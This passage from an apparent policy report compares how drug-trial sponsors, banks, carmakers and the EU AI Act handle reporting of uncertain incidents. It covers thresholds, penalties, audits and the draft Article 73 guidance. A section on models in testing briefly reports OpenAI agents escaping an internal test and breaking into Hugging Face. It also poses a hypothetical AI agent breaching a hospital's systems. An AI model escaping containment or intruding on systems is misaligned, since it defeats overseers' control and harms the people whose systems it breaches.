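
The FDA had already tried to reduce the number of reports. Its *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) explained that sponsors may have been over-reporting serious events that they had little reason to blame on the drug, and that this "noise" could delay the discovery of a real danger. Under the new rule, which took effect in March 2011, a sponsor must send an urgent report about an individual case only if the event is serious, unexpected and suspected, meaning that there is evidence to suggest the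 drug caused it.

FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), a draft of its later advice, says that one case can be enough evidence to report. Examples are liver injury, which is rare and a well-known effect of drugs, and a torn tendon, which few patients would have anyway. If the problem is common among such patients, the sponsor should compare how often it occurs with and without the drug, and report only if it is more frequent with the drug. The EU's rule for medical devices is nearly the opposite, since it requires manufacturers to report when they are uncertain.

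In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016) examined the FDA office that handles cancer drugs. It received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. The number per drug application rose slightly after the new rule. Of 160 reports picked at random from 2015, only 22 (14%) were informative.

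Mezher gives enough of the other figures to work out roughly what was wrong with the rest:

| What the report described | Reports out of 160 |
|---|---|
| A side effect already listed in the drug's documents | about 86 |
| An event that failed one of the other two tests | about 36 |
| An event that met all three tests but was anticipated | 16 |
| Something informative | 22 |

"Anticipated" events are those that the patients in a trial would be likely to have anyway, because of their age or illness.

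By the formula in the second section, a report with a 14% chance of mattering is worth sending if a useful report averts harm worth more than about seven times the cost of handling a report, so a 14% share is not low in itself. But that average includes the large group at the top of the table. A sponsor can check whether a side effect is already on the list, so most of those 86 reports involved little doubt about whether the rule required them. They would also have been unnecessary under a report-if-in-doubt rule. The audit is therefore better evidence that companies report what they know the rule doesn't require than that they resolve real doubts in favour of reporting.

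The audit sampled only 160 reports, so the true share of informative ones could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 20%. FDA officials judged the reports against the FDA's own criteria and did not measure whether each report led anyone to change a trial. The audit covered one office, whose patients have an unusually large number of serious medical problems. Most importantly, it looked only at reports that sponsors had sent and not at the events they had left out, so it cannot show how many dangers a company that reported more selectively would miss.

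### Why sponsors kept sending them

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership of public bodies and companies, surveyed 28 sponsors and 201 people at trial sites in late 2014 and carried out 20 interviews (CTTI, 2016). Most sponsors thought the 2010 rule was reasonable and could reduce the number of useless reports, but they were worried about applying it, because under-reporting might bring inspections or audits. Another concern was that, in a lawsuit, a sponsor might appear to have hidden events if it had marked few as related to the drug and the investigators had marked many.

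International rules added to the number of reports. Under the American rule, the sponsor judges whether the drug caused the event, but an international guideline recommends reporting if either the sponsor or the investigator thinks it did. A company running one trial in several countries finds it simpler to apply the broader test everywhere. Some sponsors also did not want to overrule a doctor who had seen the patient.

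A sponsor loses very little by sending a useless report. Its staff have to write the report, but the FDA and the investigators, who may be spread across hundreds of sites in a large trial, have to read it. As an invented example, if a report goes to 200 sites and each spends 15 minutes processing it, one needless report uses up 50 hours of other people's time. Some of the people surveyed thought the electronic portals that sponsors had built to make reports easier for sites to handle might be masking the over-reporting. In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow complains that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often.

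Two companies had stopped doing so. One cut its reports to the FDA and American investigators by more than 90% within six weeks. The other cut its reports to the FDA by about 50% and those to investigators by about 80%. Both hired more doctors to review events in teams, trained them in how much evidence the rule required and made them write down their reasons. The companies treated an event with too little information as unrelated to the drug, and sent follow-up reports only when they had new information that an investigator could act on. Both needed support from senior managers to make these changes.

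These companies were under the same law as everyone else, so a change in the rules cannot explain the fall. Much of the volume must have come from the companies' own caution. But CTTI chose the two as examples of good practice, and the poster does not compare the events they stopped reporting with what the drugs later turned out to do. It is therefore unclear whether the 90% cut removed only noise or also a few early warnings.

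In December 2025 the FDA replaced its 2012 guidance for sponsors with a new version that it describes as non-binding (FDA, 2025). RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), from an association of quality-assurance professionals, gives the aim as reducing "over-reporting", which was also the aim in 2010. Nobody has yet repeated the audit to see whether the newer guidance worked.

British staff describe similar worries. Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, held four focus groups with 23 people from ten of the UK's 52 registered academic trials units. Participants were anxious about getting a decision wrong in either direction. One said that collecting everything produced "loads and loads of noise". Another suspected that doctors at the trial sites tended to tick "unrelated", so that "we may be massively under reporting" unexpected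 reactions. Sites may filter out events that matter while the central office forwards ones that don't, and a regulator that saw only the totals could not detect either problem.

The groups were small, consisted of volunteers, and met before new British rules simplified reporting in April 2026. Still, they suggest that telling people to use their judgement does not help much if those people expect someone to criticise it later.

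People expect side effects in a drug trial, and reporting one rarely damages the sponsor's business, whereas an AI company that reports a fault in a product already on sale may lose customers. The AI company is therefore less likely than the sponsor to send too many reports. Drug sponsors also have a list of known side effects and often a comparison group. Most AI developers have neither, so a rule that required evidence of a causal link would let them leave far more incidents unreported than it does drug sponsors.

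### Banks: many reports and little feedback

American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves the proceeds of crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. They send the reports to the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, normally within 30 days of spotting the transaction. The law forbids them to tell the customer about the report and protects them if the customer sues, so filing costs them little besides staff time. Failing to report can be very expensive. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion for failures in its money-laundering controls, including failures to report suspicious transactions.

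Takáts's model predicts that banks will report too much under these conditions. Banks sent about 62,000 of these reports in 1996, when the present system began partway through the year. By the 2023 financial year, the total for all types of business was about 4.6 million, more than seventy times as many. The number grew partly because the duty now covers casinos, securities dealers and money-transfer companies as well as banks, fraud has moved online, and software can find suspicious patterns that no clerk would have noticed. The total therefore cannot show how many reports were defensive, meaning that a bank sent them mainly to protect itself.

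Two well-known measures of how much law enforcement uses reports from financial firms seem to disagree. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that 19 of them reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated from a survey that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the same law, including routine reports of large cash payments, in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

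The 4% counts reports and the 72% counts investigators, so both can be right. An investigator can search the database for a suspect's name, find a three-year-old report and use it without contacting the bank. The 4% therefore underestimates how many reports are useful, and it comes from an industry that wants to file fewer of them. The 72% does not show how many reports were useful either, because it would not change if those investigators had all used the same 50,000 reports and nobody had opened the rest.

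Neither number comes from an audit like the FDA's, in which officials read and judged a random sample of reports. Bank reports would be harder to judge this way. A drug reviewer can see from the report whether a side effect is already known, but an unusual transfer may look trivial until an arrest years later.

Banks also seldom learn what became of their reports, which makes it hard for them to get better at choosing what to report. They have little reason to try, since nobody fines them for an unnecessary report. The Italian study mentioned earlier suggests that inspections may help.

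In October 2025 FinCEN and four banking regulators issued answers to common questions, partly to discourage defensive filing. A transaction just below $10,000, the threshold for reporting cash payments, does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also have reason to suspect that the customer is deliberately avoiding the threshold. Banks also do not have to separately review a customer after each report to see whether the suspicious behaviour has continued, a practice that had produced chains of repeat reports.

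The regulators' answer on record-keeping is the most relevant to AI law. Official guidance for bank examiners had encouraged banks to document their decisions not to report. A bank then had to choose between writing a report and writing a memo to explain why it hadn't, and an examiner could criticise the memo. The regulators now say they neither require nor expect such a record. This makes it easier not to report, without changing the threshold or the fines.

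Without a record like the one European data protection law requires, regulators are much less likely to discover a wrong decision about reporting. Banks can manage with fewer records because they already report millions of transactions. AI companies probably report too little, and without records of their decisions, a regulator would have trouble finding out what they had left out.

A bill that senators introduced in the same month would double the main reporting threshold from $5,000 to $10,000. This would remove small cases from the reporting requirement, regardless of how suspicious the bank found them. It would not reduce defensive reports on larger sums, because the fines and the cost of filing would stay the same.

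### Driving automation: allegations are enough

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes involving driving automation. The order went to 108 carmakers, technology companies and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It is probably the longest-running national duty to report incidents involving AI. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information from named companies, so Congress did not have to pass a new law.

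The order covers automated driving systems, such as the software in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires a report if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it, or if an attempt to switch it on failed during that time. The 30 seconds matter because a system may hand control back to the driver just before an impact.

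A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage are included in certain cases, for example if no other vehicle was involved.

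With these triggers, as with the European aviation list, a company mostly doesn't have to judge how dangerous an event was. It can easily tell whether an air bag inflated, and it doesn't have to decide whether the software caused the crash, which is the hardest question in the triage case and the one that drug sponsors argue about.

A company may doubt that a crash happened as described, but under the order it has "notice" once it learns of alleged facts that would meet the criteria, whether or not it has verified them. The information can come from any source and in any form, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. Suppose a driver emails a carmaker to claim that the driver-assistance system was on when her car hit a cyclist. The carmaker must report within five days, even if it thinks she is mistaken and hasn't yet retrieved the car's data.

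Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes the same principle in an earlier version of the order, which allowed only one day to report. The order thus sets a very low standard of belief without mentioning doubt. A company also doesn't need to retract a report of an allegation that turns out to be false, because the driver did make the claim. It sends an update instead, and can ask NHTSA to replace a report that contains an error.

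The company must send whatever it knows by the deadline and explain any gaps. Asking NHTSA a question does not extend the deadline. The company must update the report when it receives new information, but according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's web page for people who use the data, it does not have to look for any. A report may therefore stay incomplete permanently unless NHTSA opens its own investigation. American consumer product law is stricter because it treats a company as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have found.

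The maximum penalty for reporting late, incompletely or untruthfully is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. Actual fines have been smaller. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise's early reports left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported some crashes several months late.

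### What the crash counts can show

In the first ten months or so, up to May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. These counts were not a safety ranking, though many newspapers treated them as one.

Tesla's cars send data to the company, so it can learn within minutes that an air bag has inflated. Another carmaker may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. If neither the owner nor the car's records mention the driver-assistance system, the crash never enters NHTSA's data. A company that monitors its cars carefully therefore looks more dangerous than one that doesn't. NHTSA warns readers about this and says they should not assume the reports represent all crashes.

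The reports do not include the number of vehicles on the road or the miles they travelled. If company A reports 50 crashes in 5 million miles and company B reports 20 in 1 million miles, B crashes twice as often per mile, but the order's data contain only the crash counts. Growth also distorts comparisons over time. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, went from about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024 to about 250,000 in April 2025, so its monthly crash reports would have risen by around two-thirds even if its cars had driven just as safely. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which lets outsiders estimate its crash rate.

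One crash can also appear several times, because companies file a new version with each update and a carmaker and a software supplier may both report the same event. NHTSA gives matching reports a common identifier, but it can't always do so if a field such as the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. Some companies have classified driver-assistance systems as automated driving, or the reverse. A company that doesn't know which type of system was on can enter "unknown" and refer to the written narrative. NHTSA then leaves the crash out of its charts. The company can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, so the public may never see the explanation.

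Despite these defects, the reports help NHTSA identify crashes that need investigation, which is the purpose it gives them. One detailed account of a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian is enough to start an inquiry, however many miles the company's cars have driven. The order is inadequate only as a source of safety statistics, and an AI regulator could avoid some of that problem by asking each company every quarter how much its system had been used.

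### The cuts of 2023 and 2025

The original order was demanding. Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies* lists its requirements, including an update ten days after the company learned of a serious crash and monthly reports of all other automated-driving crashes that caused an injury or property damage. In 2023 the second amendment introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The third amendment, issued in April 2025, went much further:

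| | Original order, 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
| Updates | After ten days, then monthly if there is news | When the company receives new information |
| Minor crash, automated driving | Any injury or property damage | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, with some exceptions |
| Level 2 crash that ends only in a tow-away | Reportable | Not reportable |
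| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| A month with no crashes | Report anyway | No report |

NHTSA lost almost no information when it ended reports for months without incidents. It also lost little by ending duplicate reports, although relying on a single reporter creates the risk that each company leaves the job to the other. The order guards against this by making every company responsible for either reporting the crash or ensuring that another has done so.

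The other cuts removed information. If a driver-assistance system kept steering cars into ditches without inflating the air bags or seriously hurting anyone, it could cause many tow-away crashes, and reports of those could warn the regulator before someone was badly hurt. NHTSA still requires these reports for automated driving, where there may be no human driver to prevent the next crash. It can also learn of defects from complaints and its other reporting rules, so the loss may be small. The extra four days to report serious crashes matter if a fault could injure someone else that week, but a report on the fifth day should contain more facts.

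Changes like these break the data series. NHTSA's current files begin on 16 June 2025, and older reports are in an archive. A drop in reported minor crashes from the first half of 2025 to the second would not show that the cars had improved.

The third amendment was still in force in June 2026, and the reporting duty continues until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes the order again. In a 2026 notice about the data collection, the agency did not propose a return to the older requirements and described the amendments as having removed "unnecessary and duplicative requirements". It has not published an estimate of the value of the removed reports, so outsiders can judge the change only by reasoning about each deletion, as above.

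### Threshold, penalty and the cost of a useless report

People often blame a flood of reports on a low threshold, but the penalty for silence and the low cost of sending a useless report can each produce one as well. The three examples combine these causes differently:

| | Reporting threshold | Penalty for silence | Cost to the company of a useless report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Fairly high since 2011: evidence that the drug was the cause | Fear of inspections, audits and lawsuits | Very low; others read it |
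| Banks | Low: a "reason to suspect" | Very large fines | Staff time, with protection from lawsuits |
| Driving automation | Low for belief, narrow for events | Moderate fines so far | Some bad publicity, since NHTSA publishes the reports |

The drug trials provide the clearest evidence about the threshold. The FDA raised it in 2011 and the number of reports did not fall, while the penalties and the cost of sending a report stayed roughly the same. There was no control group, however, and the number might have risen faster without the new rule. The two companies that cut their reports did so by changing their own practice under an unchanged law, which strengthens the case that the threshold alone does not determine the number of reports. If a lawmaker removed a report-if-in-doubt rule from an AI law but kept a heavy fine for failing to report, companies that can report cheaply might likewise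 not report less.

Lowering the threshold need not cause a flood of reports. NHTSA accepts unverified claims, about the lowest standard of belief a regulator can set, and it received a few hundred reports in the first ten months. The named triggers, the small number of companies and the limited number of cars with the systems its order covers all kept the volume down. If the order had asked for any "unsafe behaviour" by the software, the vagueness of that phrase would have mattered much more than the low standard of proof, because a robotaxi brakes too sharply many times a day.

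The effect of the penalty is harder to isolate. Banks face the largest fines and send the most reports, but they also handle billions of transactions, and each report costs them little to file. No regulator has raised fines for some banks and not others, which would be needed to separate these effects. Takáts's evidence from 1999 onwards could be explained by fines or by better detection software.

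Disclosing an incident harms AI developers more than it harms banks. This should discourage useless reports more effectively than any fee, but it also discourages useful ones. Fully protecting AI companies from that harm while keeping high fines for failing to report would move them closer to the banks' position. Partial protection therefore seems safer, along with a list of reportable events that companies can identify without judgement.

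Cars also show how much a count depends on what the company can observe. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can search its logs, much as Tesla can query its cars. A developer that releases a model for download is more like a carmaker whose vehicles send back no data, and may learn of a failure only from a news story. Under a duty based on notice, the chatbot developer would report more incidents, even if the downloadable model caused more harm. A regulator should expect this and avoid publishing rankings of companies by number of reports, since a company that feared ranking high could lower its count by keeping fewer logs.

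For AI, the FDA's audit is probably the most useful study to copy, since officials could read 160 randomly chosen reports in a few weeks. They would also need a sample of logged events that companies had decided not to report, which the FDA's auditors did not have. If 14% of the reports and 1% of the unreported events mattered, companies would have left out 10 important events if 1,000 went unreported, and 10,000 if a million did.

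## How the EU's AI rules treat doubtful cases

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls lift doors. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider is the company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Neither article has a rule for providers that are unsure whether they must report.

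### Four harms and three deadlines

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

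The harm must have happened, so the duty doesn't cover near misses.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. It must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

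After a death, the provider must report "as soon as it suspects" that its system was the cause, which is a lower standard than a reasonable likelihood. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. Each doubtful report would therefore start a legal deadline for officials, even if they decided no action was needed.

Article 73 does not apply to any systems yet. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

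Even then, the company that supplies the triage model would have little to report under Article 73, because the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights when the AI system is a medical device. The company would report the 71-year-old patient's case under the device rule instead. It might have to report under the AI Act if the model ranked women lower than men with the same symptoms.

### The fifteenth day

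Suppose AI software closes a lift's doors while an 80-year-old man is getting in, and he falls and breaks his hip. The logs show nothing unusual, and he may just have stumbled. After 15 days, the lift company still thinks there is only a 30% chance that the software contributed. Article 73 can be read either as requiring the company to report this or as not requiring it.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act can be read in two ways when a company doesn't know whether its software led to someone's fall. On the first reading, the company may investigate, but it must report the fall within 15 days even if it still doesn't know, because the article requires a report "in any event" by then. On the second reading, the fall is a serious incident only if the software led to it. A company that doesn't know whether it did isn't yet aware of a serious incident, so the 15 days haven't started. An aircraft designer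 can gain time in the same way under European aviation law.

The reading that favours reporting better explains the deadline. If the company could always wait until it found a likely link, the deadline would add little, because the company would then have to report immediately anyway. But Article 73 sets no limit on this reading, and without one the company would have to report every fall near one of its lifts. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, gives the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company might report to avoid the fine, or rely on the other reading if it feared lawsuits more.

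Under that reading, a company would also benefit from not investigating. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay and assess the risk, but only after it has reported the incident. Other parts of the Act require providers to monitor their systems after sale, which makes it harder to stay ignorant. However, monitoring may show only that a door closed normally.

### The Commission's draft guidance

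The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). It does not appear to have published a final version, which the postponement of the high-risk rules has made less urgent. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is therefore the best available evidence of how officials would handle doubt.

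The draft's test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Certainty isn't necessary, but the draft's awkward wording seems to treat "reasonably likely" as meaning "more probable" than not. If so, the lift company would not have to report a fall with a 30% chance that the software contributed. Lift companies could leave out 100 such falls, although the software would have contributed to about 30 of them. With the invented figures in the second section, a report became worth sending once that chance reached 0.5%.

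The harm can also result from a human decision. The draft's examples include a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because software misread a scan, and a lender who refuses a loan because software wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. But the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, so a provider could blame the doctor for trusting the software. The doctor could reply that this trust was predictable, and the draft does count reasonably foreseeable misuse.

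The draft removes some of the doubt about severity. A condition that requires a hospital stay counts as serious harm to health, so even one night might be enough. Property damage must exceed 5% of the purchase price and meet other tests, so €800 of damage to a €20,000 machine would not qualify.

The draft does less to clarify when a provider becomes aware of an incident. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. This makes each less likely to leave the report to the other. But the draft doesn't define awareness, so it leaves unclear whether the lift company's 15 days have started.

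Only one passage of the draft explains what to do in an uncertain case. If a company can't tell within two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible, it should submit an initial report. This rule covers only that question, and it may rarely apply. Other EU laws already require reports of disruptions in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the draft exempts AI systems used in those areas from Article 73, except for breaches of fundamental rights.

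The draft's default for doubtful breaches of fundamental rights is not to report them. Article 3(49) does not require such a breach to be serious, but the Commission would limit the reporting duty to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission is concerned that authorities might otherwise receive reports of incidents that need no action from them, a concern the FDA also had about drug trials.

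However, discrimination usually comes to light through individual cases. A woman who complains that software rejected her application cannot know whether it rejected thousands of others. The provider could check across all its customers, but under the draft it would not have to report anything until it found a large-scale problem. The draft gives no figure for "large scale".

### Criticism from the consultation

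The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have widely criticized the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) because many of its terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to build reporting procedures around them.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident. They give the example of the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit agreement. Automated trading systems also reacted to each other in the 2010 "flash crash", when market value fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes.

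The draft's test of causation works badly for such events. Suppose ten trading programs contribute to a crash that any nine of them would have caused. Each provider can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its program, so none has to report. The Commission could reply that its test concerns the harm "in its concrete form", and that the crash would have gone slightly differently with nine programs. But by that standard nearly every program in the market would be a cause.

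Fernández Ashman and her colleagues want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between systems. This would remove doubt about whether such incidents count, but it would not settle which of the ten providers should report them. Each provider sees only its own program's trades.

### What the AI Act left out of the device rule

Article 73 closely follows Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, so the differences between them stand out:

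| | Medical devices, Article 87 | High-risk AI, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that might have happened but did not | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Causal link, in ordinary cases | "Reasonably possible" | "Reasonable likelihood" |
| Ordinary limit | 15 days | 15 days |
| Ten-day limit | Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death |
| Two-day limit | Serious public health threat | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement |
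| Whose awareness starts the clock | The manufacturer's | The provider's or, where applicable, the deployer's |
| Incomplete first report | Allowed | Allowed |
| Periodic summaries of similar incidents | Allowed by agreement | No provision |
| Manufacturer or provider unsure whether to report | Must report | No provision |

The AI Act is stricter in one respect, since the reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident. Otherwise it requires less. A 30% chance is a reasonable possibility, but many people would not call it a likelihood. That difference in wording could settle whether the lift company has to report, before it mattered that the Act doesn't tell companies to report when uncertain.

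The incomplete first report helps a provider that knows it must report but lacks some of the details, but it does not replace that command. Article 73 permits such a report but does not require it, though the draft guidance recommends one where it is needed to meet the deadline.

The device rule includes a command to report uncertain cases, straight after its paragraph on incomplete reports. The AI Act has a nearly identical paragraph on incomplete reports but moves on to investigations without that command. A company's lawyer could argue that legislators knew the device rule and chose to leave doubtful cases to the provider. A regulator could answer that the duty exists to give authorities an early warning, the first aim listed in the draft guidance, and that waiting for certainty defeats this aim. The omission may also have a practical explanation. High-risk AI covers areas from exam marking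 to border control, so a command to report every uncertain case might produce far more reports than it does for devices.

The omission matters most for events that turn out to be harmless. Not reporting them can break the device rule, but an AI provider that had doubts and did not report has probably broken no rule. If its system did cause the harm, the authority would probably have to show that the link had been reasonably likely on the facts the provider had. Unlike data protection law on breaches, Article 73 does not require the provider to record why it decided not to report, so the authority might have little evidence.

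### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 already applies, but only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

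Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, leaves even more room for doubt than Article 73. It does not say how sure a provider must be before reporting and sets no deadline in days, and the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for models.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted, fills some of these gaps. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, companies that signed the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only this chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. Signatories must send an initial report within these limits, except in exceptional circumstances:

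| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

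Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

The reporting duty applies if signatories "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. This phrase combines a weak standard, suspicion, with a stronger one, likelihood. But the time limits run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. Suppose a developer reads that an unidentified AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers, and its engineers think there is a 40% chance that the agent used their model. The developer could argue that it did not become aware until it confirmed this from logs two weeks later, and that the five-day limit started then.

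The Code makes it harder for a developer to remain unaware of incidents. Unlike American carmakers, signatories must look for them in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and must make it easier for users and other companies to report to them. They must also keep records for at least five years.

The Code handles missing details better than the OECD's form. A signatory that lacks required information says so in the report. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures, so the Code doesn't specify how to close a report if the model turns out not to have been involved. The signatory would presumably explain this in its next update, but the Code has nothing like the NRC's retraction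 procedure.

Signatories' reports are not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeats this principle in its reporting template, according to act legal. This protection resembles the one for American device manufacturers and is just as weak against lawsuits.

The Code has no instruction to report when in doubt either, but parts of it could support one. Signatories agree to interpret all their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and they recognise the precautionary principle where scientific data are incomplete. The AI Office could also handle a broad reporting rule more easily than national authorities. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, although they warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

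The Code's main addition to the law is cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). An agent that broke into a company and only copied files might not have caused serious harm to property. In its draft guidance, the European Commission treats the Code's commitment as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, so it evidently accepts that breaches are reportable. But in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission acknowledges that its interpretation does not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms.

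### Models still in testing

The most disputed question is whether Article 55 covers incidents that happen before a company releases a model. It became urgent after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI informed the AI Office, which has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

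Constantin also reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data, so an agent that escapes from a closed test doesn't fit the exception well. A company also becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market.

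Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage at which a model acquires its general abilities. Later development by the same company, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. Parts of the Act support this broader view. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, and it may know this before training ends. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

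The preamble gives the Commission only limited help, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. If the exemption clearly covers an unreleased model, the word "development" in a recital cannot bring that model back into the Act. The Commission could answer that the definition is unclear. If a company trains a model for release, tests it for months and then sells it, "development" could refer to the company's work on that model before the sale.

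Under that interpretation, the duty to report may depend on whether the company releases the model. If a model causes a serious incident during testing in March and the company releases it in June, the Commission can argue that the incident belongs to the lifecycle of a model that is now on the market. The "without undue delay" period would presumably start in June at the latest, and by then an early warning would have lost much of its value. If the company decides that the model is too dangerous to release, it may never have a duty to report, because it never places the model on the market.

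Existing models are easier cases, because a company that uses a model already on sale in an internal test cannot easily claim that the test took place before release. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A company that is unsure whether the exemption applies could ask the AI Office, but the Office's answer, like its guidelines, would not bind a court. The company can report voluntarily in the meantime, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they briefed the Commission before making their incidents public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

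## How American and Australian AI rules treat doubtful cases

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so most American duties to report AI incidents come from the states. California was first with SB 53, signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy much of SB 53 and take effect at the start of 2027. Federal agencies have so far relied on voluntary guidance and public demands. Australia is still deciding whether to create a duty to report.

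### California's four kinds of incident

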